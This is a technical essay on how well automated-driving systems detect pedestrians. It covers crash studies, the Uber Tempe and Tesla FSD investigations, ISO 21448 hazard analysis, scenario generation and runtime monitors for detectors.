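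Pedestrian crashes are more likely to be fatal in the dark without lighting. According to *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), by IIHS and its affiliated insurance-data institute HLDI, 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in these conditions, but 36% of the fatal ones did. If AEB prevented 33% of pedestrian crashes where there is light and none in the dark without lighting, it would prevent 0.86 × 33% = 28% of all pedestrian crashes, but only 0.64 × 33% = 21% of the fatal ones.

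Cicchino estimated a 21% reduction in serious and fatal crashes with the first method and a 3% reduction with the second, but neither was statistically significant. When she excluded unlit roads, speed limits of 50 mph or more and turning cars, the first method gave a 52% reduction. IIHS and HLDI asked NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require pedestrian AEB that works in all light conditions.

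### A larger fleet and a smaller effect

PARTS, a partnership between car makers and NHTSA, has much more data and finds a much smaller benefit. MITRE, which runs the partnership, put the reduction at 9% in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives 8.5% for crashes with at least a possible injury and 10.0% for serious and fatal ones, though the 10.0% figure is very uncertain. The partnership linked factory records of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states.

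The two groups counted different crashes. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom a system built to recognise pedestrians may handle badly, and its cars went back to model year 2015. The results are also closer than they first appear, because 8.5% lies inside the interval from Cicchino's second method (5% to 41%), though below the interval from her first (14% to 38%). Nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of crashes and how much from the choice of cars. A developer who quotes 27% as the benefit of pedestrian AEB is using the more favourable of two serious estimates.

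PARTS's newest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked at cars that had hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle, and compared the share that had pedestrian AEB under different conditions. Suppose half of all cars have a system that prevents 30% of crashes by day and none at night. Equipped cars would then make up 41% (0.7 / 1.7) of the cars that crash by day and 50% of those that crash at night. An unusually high share of equipped cars in one condition may therefore mean that the system works less well in that condition.

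Light made no significant difference among the 7,447 crashes in the PARTS analysis, whereas Cicchino's study of 646 crashes found a contrast between light and dark. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a system that prevents few crashes overall has little benefit to lose in the dark. If half the cars had AEB, 14% of crashes happened on unlit roads, and AEB prevented 10% of crashes where there was light and none on unlit roads, cars with AEB would make up 47.4% of those in crashes in the light and 50% in the dark. A simple comparison of 7,447 crashes would detect that difference only about one time in three. If AEB prevented 33% of crashes in the light, as in Cicchino's study, the same comparison would almost certainly detect the difference. The PARTS result is therefore evidence against a contrast as large as Cicchino's in the wider fleet, but it doesn't show that these systems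 work as well in the dark.

In contrast, a smaller Swedish study by Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, found that the benefit of AEB for pedestrians and cyclists varied with lighting. They considered this benefit too low to protect people sufficiently at today's speed limits. When a crash did happen, the injuries were no less severe if the car had AEB.

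In the newest PARTS study, cars with pedestrian AEB were over-represented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19 and 65 or over. The study did not report the same for younger children, although it had separate categories for them and the image benchmarks showed a large gap between children and adults. This is weak evidence that the gap disappears on the road, because rear impacts involve no pedestrian whose age could serve as a comparison, and equipped cars may drive more often where teenagers or older people walk.

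Even a clear difference between conditions may have nothing to do with perception. In the same study, cars with ordinary AEB were over-represented in rear-end crashes on ice and snow. PARTS names poor traction and sensor limits as possible reasons, but a police report doesn't show whether the car braked too late or slid.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless fleets record their own mileage, which makes an overall crash rate easier to calculate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. This is strong evidence that a complete system with cameras, radar and lidar can protect pedestrians well. The reduction also reflects cautious speeds and the choice of roads. A single rate for all pedestrians does not show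 whether children or people in dark clothes benefit as much as others.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most comparable situations, but at dawn and dusk their odds were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles.

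The study sampled crashes rather than miles driven, so part of this ratio could reflect when the vehicles were on the road. If automated cars did twice as large a share of their driving at dawn and dusk as human drivers did, that alone would double the odds ratio, leaving a factor of about 2.6 to explain. Low sun and rapidly changing light are plausible causes, but the analysis included crashes of all kinds, even those in which another driver hit the automated car, and did not examine any detector's output.

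### What police reports leave out

The newest PARTS study used police data on light, weather, road surface, road layout, the driver's age, and the age and movements of the person hit. It did not include clothing or skin tone. People in wheelchairs share a category with people on scooters, so this source cannot provide the separate data on wheelchair users that the benchmarks also lack.

Police officers fill in crash reports mainly to establish what happened and who was at fault. They sometimes arrive after an ambulance has taken the pedestrian away. Some forms have a box for reflective clothing, but a tick does not show whether the pedestrian wore a vest or strips on the legs, and that difference had a large effect in the IIHS clothing test. To record skin tone, officers would have to rate injured people on a colour scale under street lamps, and few people would want to introduce that. The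 US register of fatal crashes includes race from death certificates, but race is a poor measure of skin tone, and the register contains no information about survivors.

Crash records often lack even basic entries. Cicchino's second method needed the speed limit, the car's manoeuvre and the point of impact. Several states did not record all of these, so she could use only 646 of her 1,483 crashes.

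Even with better forms, police would count only the people who were hit. Hardly anyone measures exposure, meaning how often cars meet people of a given kind in given conditions, including those they pass safely. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians hit at night wore reflective clothing. If 10% of all people walking at night wear it, the wearers' risk is less than half that of other pedestrians. If only 2% wear it, their risk is about two and a half times that of other pedestrians.

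The result would also combine the driver's ability to see pedestrians with the detector's ability to detect them. To isolate the detector's effect, a researcher would have to compare cars with and without AEB using only crashes that involved pedestrians in reflective clothing. If 5% of the pedestrians in Cicchino's 646 crashes had worn it, that would leave about 32 crashes for the comparison.

*Harnessing ADAS for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) uses the US register of fatal crashes to study how driver assistance performs in different light and weather. The register omits every crash that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented or made survivable, so it lacks the cases in which the system worked best.

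### The Tempe crash, second by second

A single investigation can establish a mechanism, meaning the chain of events that led from the sensors to the crash. It cannot establish a rate, because investigators select cases that ended badly. The Uber crash in Tempe is still the clearest example, because the NTSB published what the driving system had recorded about the woman before it hit her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
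|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
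| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

She was crossing the road throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it treated her as travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her, which would have made sense if she had been standing still. By 1.2 seconds she had moved fully into the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The system then began the one-second delay that Uber had built in to guard against false alarms.

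After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gently and sounded an alarm. It began the gentle slowdown and sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber allowed, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

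A benchmark that checked only the position of the bounding boxes would have counted the woman as detected for most of the approach. High recall would not have saved her, because the planner also needed a stable identity for her and her direction of movement.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which might have helped, but Uber had switched it off while the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, but the simulations suggest that a simpler system with its own view of the road could have acted when the main one did not.

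### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which millions of drivers can use. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When it began dropping radar, Tesla also added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

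NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that preliminary stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD's system for detecting reduced visibility failed to recognise common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

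In these cases, a detector and its monitor failed together. Both depended on the cameras, so glare that hid a vehicle from the detector could also keep the monitor from detecting the glare. The driver was then the last protection. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop, so a warning about a stationary obstacle has to come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it.

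Tesla started work on an update to the component on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had already had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Nine crashes are too few to estimate the update's value. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the true share it might have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

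On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and will examine six more incidents. The agency has doubts about both the original component and the updated one. This stage could give NHTSA the basis to seek a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

NHTSA next sent Tesla a letter dated 2 July 2026. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which visibility conditions it cannot recognise at all. The distances would be close to the figures outsiders lack on detection recall in each condition. The letter also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying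 on cameras alone.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between misses and false alarms. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more misses. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency saw little demonstrated hazard in the braking. The two decisions suggest that NHTSA currently considers undetected hazards more serious than needless braking, though it based each decision on separate evidence.

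The investigation covers less than its title might suggest. The letter defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear, such as dust or a light source that stops it from classifying objects. It lists ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with. The unlit roads in Cicchino's study therefore mostly fall outside the investigation, and a recall for glare would not necessarily improve detection of a pedestrian on a dark country road.

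No one can calculate a crash rate from the nine cases. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In its letter, NHTSA requests mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not the miles driven in glare or fog, so even a complete answer would not reveal the crash rate in those conditions.

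In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly active. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes, including whether poor visibility played a part. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. Public reports up to early December mention neither a recall nor a decision to close the case.

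### Cruise's doubts about children

In November 2023 Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had internal doubts about how its cars dealt with children. According to internal material he obtained, Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children, and the company could not rule out from simulations that a driverless car would hit a child. In one test the car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with its side mirror at 28 mph.

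Cruise replied that its driverless cars had performed better than a typical human benchmark, that children were its highest safety priority and that it had the lowest tolerance for any contact with them. Both accounts can be true, because a fleet that rarely meets children can have a good average record even if it handles them badly, as the example of the 5% subgroup showed. Having no collisions with children is also weak evidence that such a fleet is safe around them.

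The documents are evidence of what Cruise considered unresolved, and they add a commercial developer's concern to the benchmark results on research detectors. They do not establish that Cruise's detector missed children more often than adults. In the dummy test, the car detected the child-sized figure but failed in what it did next. To settle this, Cruise would have had to publish how often its cars failed to detect children and adults at the same distances, and how much room they left each group.

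## Hazard analysis by triggering conditions

Developers can analyse hazards such as a car's failure to detect children before a crash happens. For road vehicles, the main procedure is ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It produces structured expert judgement, so a reader can see which dangers the engineers considered and why they accepted the remaining risk. But the analysis is only as complete as its list of triggering conditions. In the published examples below, those lists cover weather, cameras, roads and traffic much better than the appearance of the people on the road.

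### The steps of ISO 21448

The engineers first describe the function and its operational design domain, including the car's speed and the capabilities of its sensors. They then identify hazards for the whole vehicle, such as not braking for a person, and rate each one for severity and controllability. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain that severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). If both ratings are above zero, the engineers have to assess the residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures.

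ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic faults, also considers how often a situation arises. A life-threatening event that is very rare and that a driver can normally control leads to no special safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers sometimes conclude from this that the component is harmless. In their counterexample, a hands-off driving function mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it. The ISO 26262 analysis led to no special requirements, but the SOTIF analysis, with the same severity and controllability, required a residual-risk assessment. A SOTIF analysis therefore does not exclude a rare combination of person and clothing just because it is rare.

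The next step is to set acceptance criteria for the residual risk. ISO gives the example of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Another common criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a system reduces the number of pedestrians hit in a city from 100 to 60 a year, but the number of children in reflective clothing among them rises from 2 to 5. The balance is positive, although these children are worse off. To rule this out, a developer has to set a separate criterion for them. The standard allows this because it defines unreasonable risk according to "valid societal moral concepts".

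The engineers then look for causes. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This does not matter on a straight road, but on a bend the radar is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead. ISO calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can cause hazardous behaviour.

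If the car's response is unacceptable, the engineers change the design. They can improve the system, restrict where or how fast it operates, hand control to a driver, or guard against misuse. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis. After that, they plan the tests, evaluate the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and decide whether the evidence supports a release. ISO added a final step in the 2022 edition, in which the developer watches for new problems after release and resolves them.

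### Shrinking the unknown

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here involve a car that stops for adults in dark coats but not for children in reflective jackets.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult in a dark coat, for whom the car stopped in tests | A child in a reflective jacket, after a test in which the car failed to brake |
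| Unknown | An adult with an umbrella, whom nobody has tested but the car would detect | The same child before anyone ran that test |

The aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the residual risk is acceptable. Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from unknown to known, but the child is safer only once a design change has made the scenario harmless.

Engineers can count the known hazardous scenarios, but they can only infer that few unknown ones are left, for example because long periods of testing turn up nothing new. That inference is weak if the tests keep sampling the same kinds of people.

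### One hazard entry in full

In ADAC's track tests, nearly all of the six cars failed to brake properly for a child dummy in reflective clothing. This is a good case for a worked entry. The example uses a hypothetical driverless car that starts to brake 0.5 seconds after a detection and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Function and domain | Driving in town at up to 40 km/h, by day and night |
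| Scenario | After dark, a child 1.15 metres tall with a reflective jacket and school bag steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead |
| Triggering condition | A small body, reflective material and headlights at night, all together |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector scores the child below its confidence threshold, perhaps because it learned from too few similar pictures |
| Hazardous behaviour | The child is not on the object list, so the car does not brake |
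| Possible harm | The car hits the child at 40 km/h |
| Rating | Severity S3, controllability C3 |
| Design change | New training pictures, a second brake trigger that reacts to any solid obstacle in the lidar data, and a limit of 30 km/h near schools after dark |
| Test | Child and adult dummies in the same three outfits, at three light levels and three speeds, with ten runs of each combination |
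| Residual risk | Rain and smaller children remain untested, so the 30 km/h limit stays in force until the car passes those tests |

The car needs 14.4 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If the child steps out 20 metres ahead, the detector has about half a second, or five frames at 10 frames per second, to detect the child.

The insufficiency is the least certain part of the entry. ADAC tested complete cars, so its results do not show whether the detectors missed the child or downstream software rejected the detection. New training images will not help if the braking logic is at fault, so the test engineers should record whether the child appeared on the object list in each run, as well as whether the car stopped.

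The speed limit also has to depend on conditions the car can recognise, such as darkness and the location of a school. It can't depend on whether a child in reflective clothing is present, because the car fails to detect that child. Suppose that under the second triggering condition the car detects the child only from 10 metres away. At 30 km/h it can stop within 9.1 metres, but at 40 km/h it would still hit the child at about 28 km/h.

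With a human driver, the controllability rating would be lower, perhaps C2, because reflective clothing makes the child easier for the driver to see. The rating would still be above zero, so the engineers would have to assess the residual risk in both cars.

The test plan has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations and 540 runs for just one way of crossing one kind of road. The hazard analysis cannot determine how many successful runs are enough, because that is a statistical question.

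### Checklists and guide words

The simplest way to find triggering conditions is to go through a list. ISO 21448 includes a list of scenario factors, which *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes as a starting point. The relevant factors depend on the sensor, the kind of road and the error under study, so investigating false alarms from a radar on motorways requires a different list from investigating position errors of a lidar in town. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the suggestions for testing perception in the standard's 2019 edition were examples, not a complete set.

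Guide words are fixed prompts that engineers apply to every function. For the function "report pedestrians", the prompts "no", "late" and "wrong" lead to a missing report, a late report and a report in the wrong place. This method reliably identifies a missing report as a possible failure, since engineers apply "no" to every detector. But they still have to think of the causes themselves, and someone who has never considered that reflective clothing could cause a missing report will not learn it from the prompt.

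*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a way of checking such a list. The developers compiled potential triggering conditions from standards and earlier research. Their method simulates the function with and without each condition to determine whether the condition impairs the function, and at what level it begins to do so. This can remove harmless conditions from the list but can't find missing ones. The developers concluded that the real world contains an infinite number of triggering conditions, too many to cover by hand.

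### Grids of situations

Situation coverage replaces the list with a grid. Engineers choose the factors, divide each into a few states and make a cell for each combination. They can then measure completeness as the share of cells that the tests or requirements cover.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to cameras. It sorts 22 factors that can degrade an image, such as a scratched lens, a misplaced sensor and low light, into five groups, including ageing, use and environment. Each factor has two or three states, and each group forms a grid with one cell for each combination of states. The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells. Knowledge about which states occur together reduced only one of them, from 144 cells to 108.

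That makes 252 situations, a manageable number. But it leaves out combinations between groups, such as a scratched lens in low light. All combinations of all five grids would come to

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 81 million

Testing each situation once would take about 153 years at one minute per simulation. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose the method but do not test a detector, and they leave the question of which situations matter most to future work.

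None of the 22 factors describes the pedestrian, so a developer could cover every cell in a grid of these factors without ever testing a child pedestrian. Adding three body sizes and three kinds of clothing would make any such grid nine times as large.

A common shortcut is to test every pair of states instead of every combination. For body size, clothing and light, with two states each, four tests are enough:

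| Person | Clothing | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Reflective | Day |
| Child | Dark | Night |
| Adult | Reflective | Night |
| Adult | Dark | Day |

Every pair occurs once, including "child and reflective" and "reflective and night". But a car with a blind spot for the one combination that matters in the worked example, a child in reflective clothing at night, could pass all four tests because none of them includes it.

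### Starting from recorded misses

Lists and grids begin with conditions that someone has already thought of. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, began with unexpected results instead. They worked at Bosch, a car-parts maker, with recordings from a car that carried four lidars. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which conditions influence which others. In their network, weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the detector misses an object. The recordings supplied the probabilities:

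P(miss | conditions) = missed objects in those conditions / all objects in those conditions

The method then looks for scenes that fit the network poorly. It calculates how unusual each object's result is and flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects are among the most unusual 5%. In a scene with 20 objects, chance would produce one such result on average, and two are enough to flag the scene. This selected an average of 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine by eye.

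The run with the most scenes flagged for misses had 62. The experts suggested new conditions for 33 and found no explanation for the other 29. Their suggestions included dense traffic, vehicle size, and cars loaded on a trailer, a condition few people would put on a checklist. They also found eight cases of labeling errors.

Adee and colleagues tested three of the suggestions by adding them to the network. Adding dense traffic reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, so the experts accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving increased the number by 29%, and they rejected it. Adding whether the scene was in a town or on a motorway reduced the number by only 4%, which they called inconclusive because just 863 of about 200,500 data points came from towns. They could not test the suggestion about cars on trailers because no labels existed for them.

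Adee and colleagues do not claim that the resulting network is complete. Dense traffic might only be a proxy for some other cause. A small number of flagged scenes isn't good evidence of completeness either, because they drew the training and test scenes at random from the same recordings, so it mainly shows that the two sets are alike. If no child in reflective clothing walked past the car, or if the labels don't distinguish such children from other pedestrians, the method has nothing to flag.

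### Searching in simulation

A simulator can create situations that the recordings lack. In an evolutionary search, a program keeps the scenarios in which the system did worst, alters them slightly and tests the system again. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) reviews one such search that found failures in obstacle avoidance that manual and random tests often missed. It also notes that these methods need a lot of configuration.

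The search can vary only what the simulator contains. To find the child in reflective clothing, it would need a simulator with child figures, changeable clothing, and a realistic model of how the cloth reflects headlights. Without these, even millions of runs would find no problem, and a developer could mistake this for evidence of safety.

### Language models that write scenarios

Several tools from 2026 use language models to propose scenarios, because these models were trained on descriptions of far more situations than one team of engineers could recall. In Hodge and colleagues' tool, one model writes a scenario and a second criticises it. A simulator runs the revised scenario, and the tool then generates similar scenarios if the system did badly or different ones if it did well.

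Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a round room without hitting obstacles. They ran it 50 times in each of 512 scenarios from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language models' scenarios. In one of the worst of these, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 144 collisions in 50 runs. The researchers recorded such clusters as a triggering condition.

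The comparison probably overstates the language models' advantage. They mostly chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed, whereas the random generators also produced emptier rooms. Testing a random generator that always used the maximum would show how much of the difference comes from crowding alone. The language models also covered fewer obstacle positions than the random generators, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. They state that their tool has no absolute measure of coverage. The test involved no people and no camera-based detector, so it does not show that the tool would find a blind spot for certain pedestrians.

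*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that bases its scenarios on NASA's collection of incident reports. An analyst can request, for instance, a scenario in which an airliner is damaged on final approach under clear skies, and then check the result against the evidence supplied with it. This keeps the scenarios credible, but people can only report what they notice, and a miss without consequences often goes unnoticed.

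*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compares hazard analyses that models from four vendors produced for systems including automatic emergency braking. The models largely agreed on which losses to prevent but differed in how many items they listed. This agreement is weak evidence that the analyses are complete, because models that learned from similar texts may omit the same things. The tool's analysis of itself also identifies two risks to its users: it may invent or misapply a safety standard, and its results may vary from run to run without the user knowing.

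### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO 21448 treats the detector as one part of a car. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the learned component itself. It covers safety requirements for the model, safety analysis of its datasets, testing, and steps after release, including retraining and renewed approval. According to Nolte and colleagues, it assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle, and it gives no specific method for deriving the model's requirements from that analysis.

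Two of its topics matter especially for blind spots: defining the input space more precisely, and restricting how often the model's output is insufficient. The input space is the set of all sensor data the model may receive. No test can show that a detector reports every pedestrian everywhere in that space, so engineers need to state where a requirement holds. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest a suitable form in an example that requires the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away "under all conditions defined in" a numbered part of the operating context. The numbered parts should together make up the whole operating context.

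Suppose a detector is required to find 99% of pedestrians at night. It does so for adults but finds only 90% of children in reflective clothing, which means it fails the requirement in one part of the input space. If it had failed in fog, the developer could exclude fog from the operational design domain. But a car that drives in towns will encounter children, so the developer has to improve the detector, add a second source of information, or make the car drive slowly enough that detecting a child later still leaves time to react.

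Whether anyone discovers a failure depends on how the engineers divide the input space. Abbaspour and colleagues derive example requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 for a component that recognises whether the car is inside its permitted area. One requirement, on bias and fairness, allows accuracy to differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. That division makes sense for a component that locates the car. An engineer who copied it for a pedestrian detector would have a fairness requirement that doesn't compare accuracy between groups of people.

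### A separate limit for each scenario

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) proposes that developers set separate limits for each driving scenario instead of one limit for all of them. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images and explains its plan in words. They degraded each of 1,996 recorded drives in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, darkening, and brightening.

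The noise limit for each scenario was the strongest noise at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its normal value. Across all scenarios, the limit was a noise level of 50. It was 70, the highest level tested, at intersections and stop signals, 50 for lane keeping, and 30 for moving right around an obstacle, though this last figure is based on only seven recordings.

A second number measures how severe the failures are. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the cases in which the degraded images changed the model's explanation and grouped them by how far the planned path moved. The two most severe groups contained 11.8% of these cases at stop signals, 8.8% at intersections and 2.9% in lane keeping. Some of the scenarios that tolerated the most noise therefore also had the most severe failures, which a single noise limit would hide. The proposed "safety envelope" records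 both numbers for each scenario.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at intersections are rare but serious. Their counts only partly support this. The explanation changed in 36% of the degraded intersection cases, compared with 26% in lane keeping. Severe changes at intersections were 3.1% of all degraded cases, and those at stop signals were 2.9%, which reverses the order of the two. The severity measure is also indirect, since a large shift in the path does not necessarily lead to a collision.

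The same approach could reveal a detector's blind spot for certain people. A developer could measure, for a child and an adult in each outfit, how much darkness or noise there can be before the detector stops working reliably, and how late the car brakes when conditions are worse than that. Priyadershi and Frtunikj distinguish scenarios only by what the car is doing, such as following another vehicle, so their results average over everyone the car encounters.

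### Conditions that nobody lists

Under ISO 21448, engineers can treat a person's appearance as a triggering condition, because the term covers any specific condition of a scenario, including a reflective jacket. But the standard's definitions do little to suggest this. Its definition of a scene lists time, weather, lighting, parts of the road, and "objects/actors" that may be static or moving. It does not mention body size, clothing, skin tone or wheelchairs. An engineer who works through the listed terms one by one will think of rain but may overlook a reflective school bag.

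The standards may change. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the British edition of ISO 21448, is under review. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first part of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a full standard to follow ISO/PAS 8800, which will begin with definitions and concepts. Adding people's features to the standard lists would be an easy improvement, because developers would then have to explain why they had not tested them. It would not solve the problem of combinations, since a list with separate entries for children, reflective clothing and night could still lead to the four tests that missed the child.

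Defenders of the method can reply that it does not depend on a perfect list, because field monitoring reveals what the engineers overlooked. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every situation, so when evidence from the road shows that an assumption was wrong, they must reassess and update the system, and in severe cases take the fleet off the road. This is a good reason to monitor, and monitoring has an advantage over any list because real traffic contains combinations that nobody would have thought of.

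But a miss seldom shows up in the car's own records. Suppose a fleet encounters a child in reflective clothing stepping out at night once every 200,000 kilometres and fails to detect half of these children. If one miss in 20 leaves a trace, such as a collision or a driver's emergency braking, the developer learns of one miss every 8 million kilometres on average, a distance over which the cars miss 20 children. Even a trace is useful only if someone can find it, and finding traces was already a problem in Tesla's search for crashes.

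Developers can find some missed detections afterwards. If a car first detects a child at 8 metres, a program can check the recording to see whether the child was already visible at 30 metres. This reveals late detections, but not children the car never detects. To find those, developers need a second sensor, a driver's reaction or a person who reviews the video.

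## Experiments with runtime monitors and backup sensors

A runtime monitor has to catch a detector's misses while there is still time to act. The detector's confidence scores help little, because each score belongs to a reported box and a missed person has no box. *Failing to Learn* (2017), an early attempt to find a driving detector's misses automatically, points out that test drivers spot false alarms more easily than misses, since a false alarm often makes the car stop or swerve for no reason.

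In published experiments, runtime monitors catch some of the detector's misses, but those that catch most usually raise so many false alarms that a car could hardly drive. A second sensor can find people the detector never reported, as long as the two don't fail in the same conditions.

### What a monitor can observe

| What the monitor observes | Example of an alarm | Can it reveal a person the detector never reported? |
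|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Glare or dirt on the lens | No, it shows only that misses are more likely |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A picture unlike the training pictures | No, for the same reason |
| The detector's uncertainty or internal activity | Activity like that during earlier misses | Sometimes, but usually without saying where the person is |
| Consistency over time | A pedestrian disappears from the list between two frames | No, she has to be on the list first |
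| Disagreement with another sensor | Lidar points where the list has no object | Yes, if the other sensor registers her |

Tesla's degradation detection, which failed to recognise glare in several crashes, belongs in the first row.

Several experiments use the same three measures. Safety gain is the share of all pictures in which the detector is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm. Residual hazard is the share in which the detector is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. Availability cost is the share in which the detector is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

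### Unfamiliar pictures and actual errors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors for a detector that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted approach. The second measured four properties of the picture, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected values that were rare in training. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

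The detector made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated test pictures. The published figures give these shares:

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% |
| Picture properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

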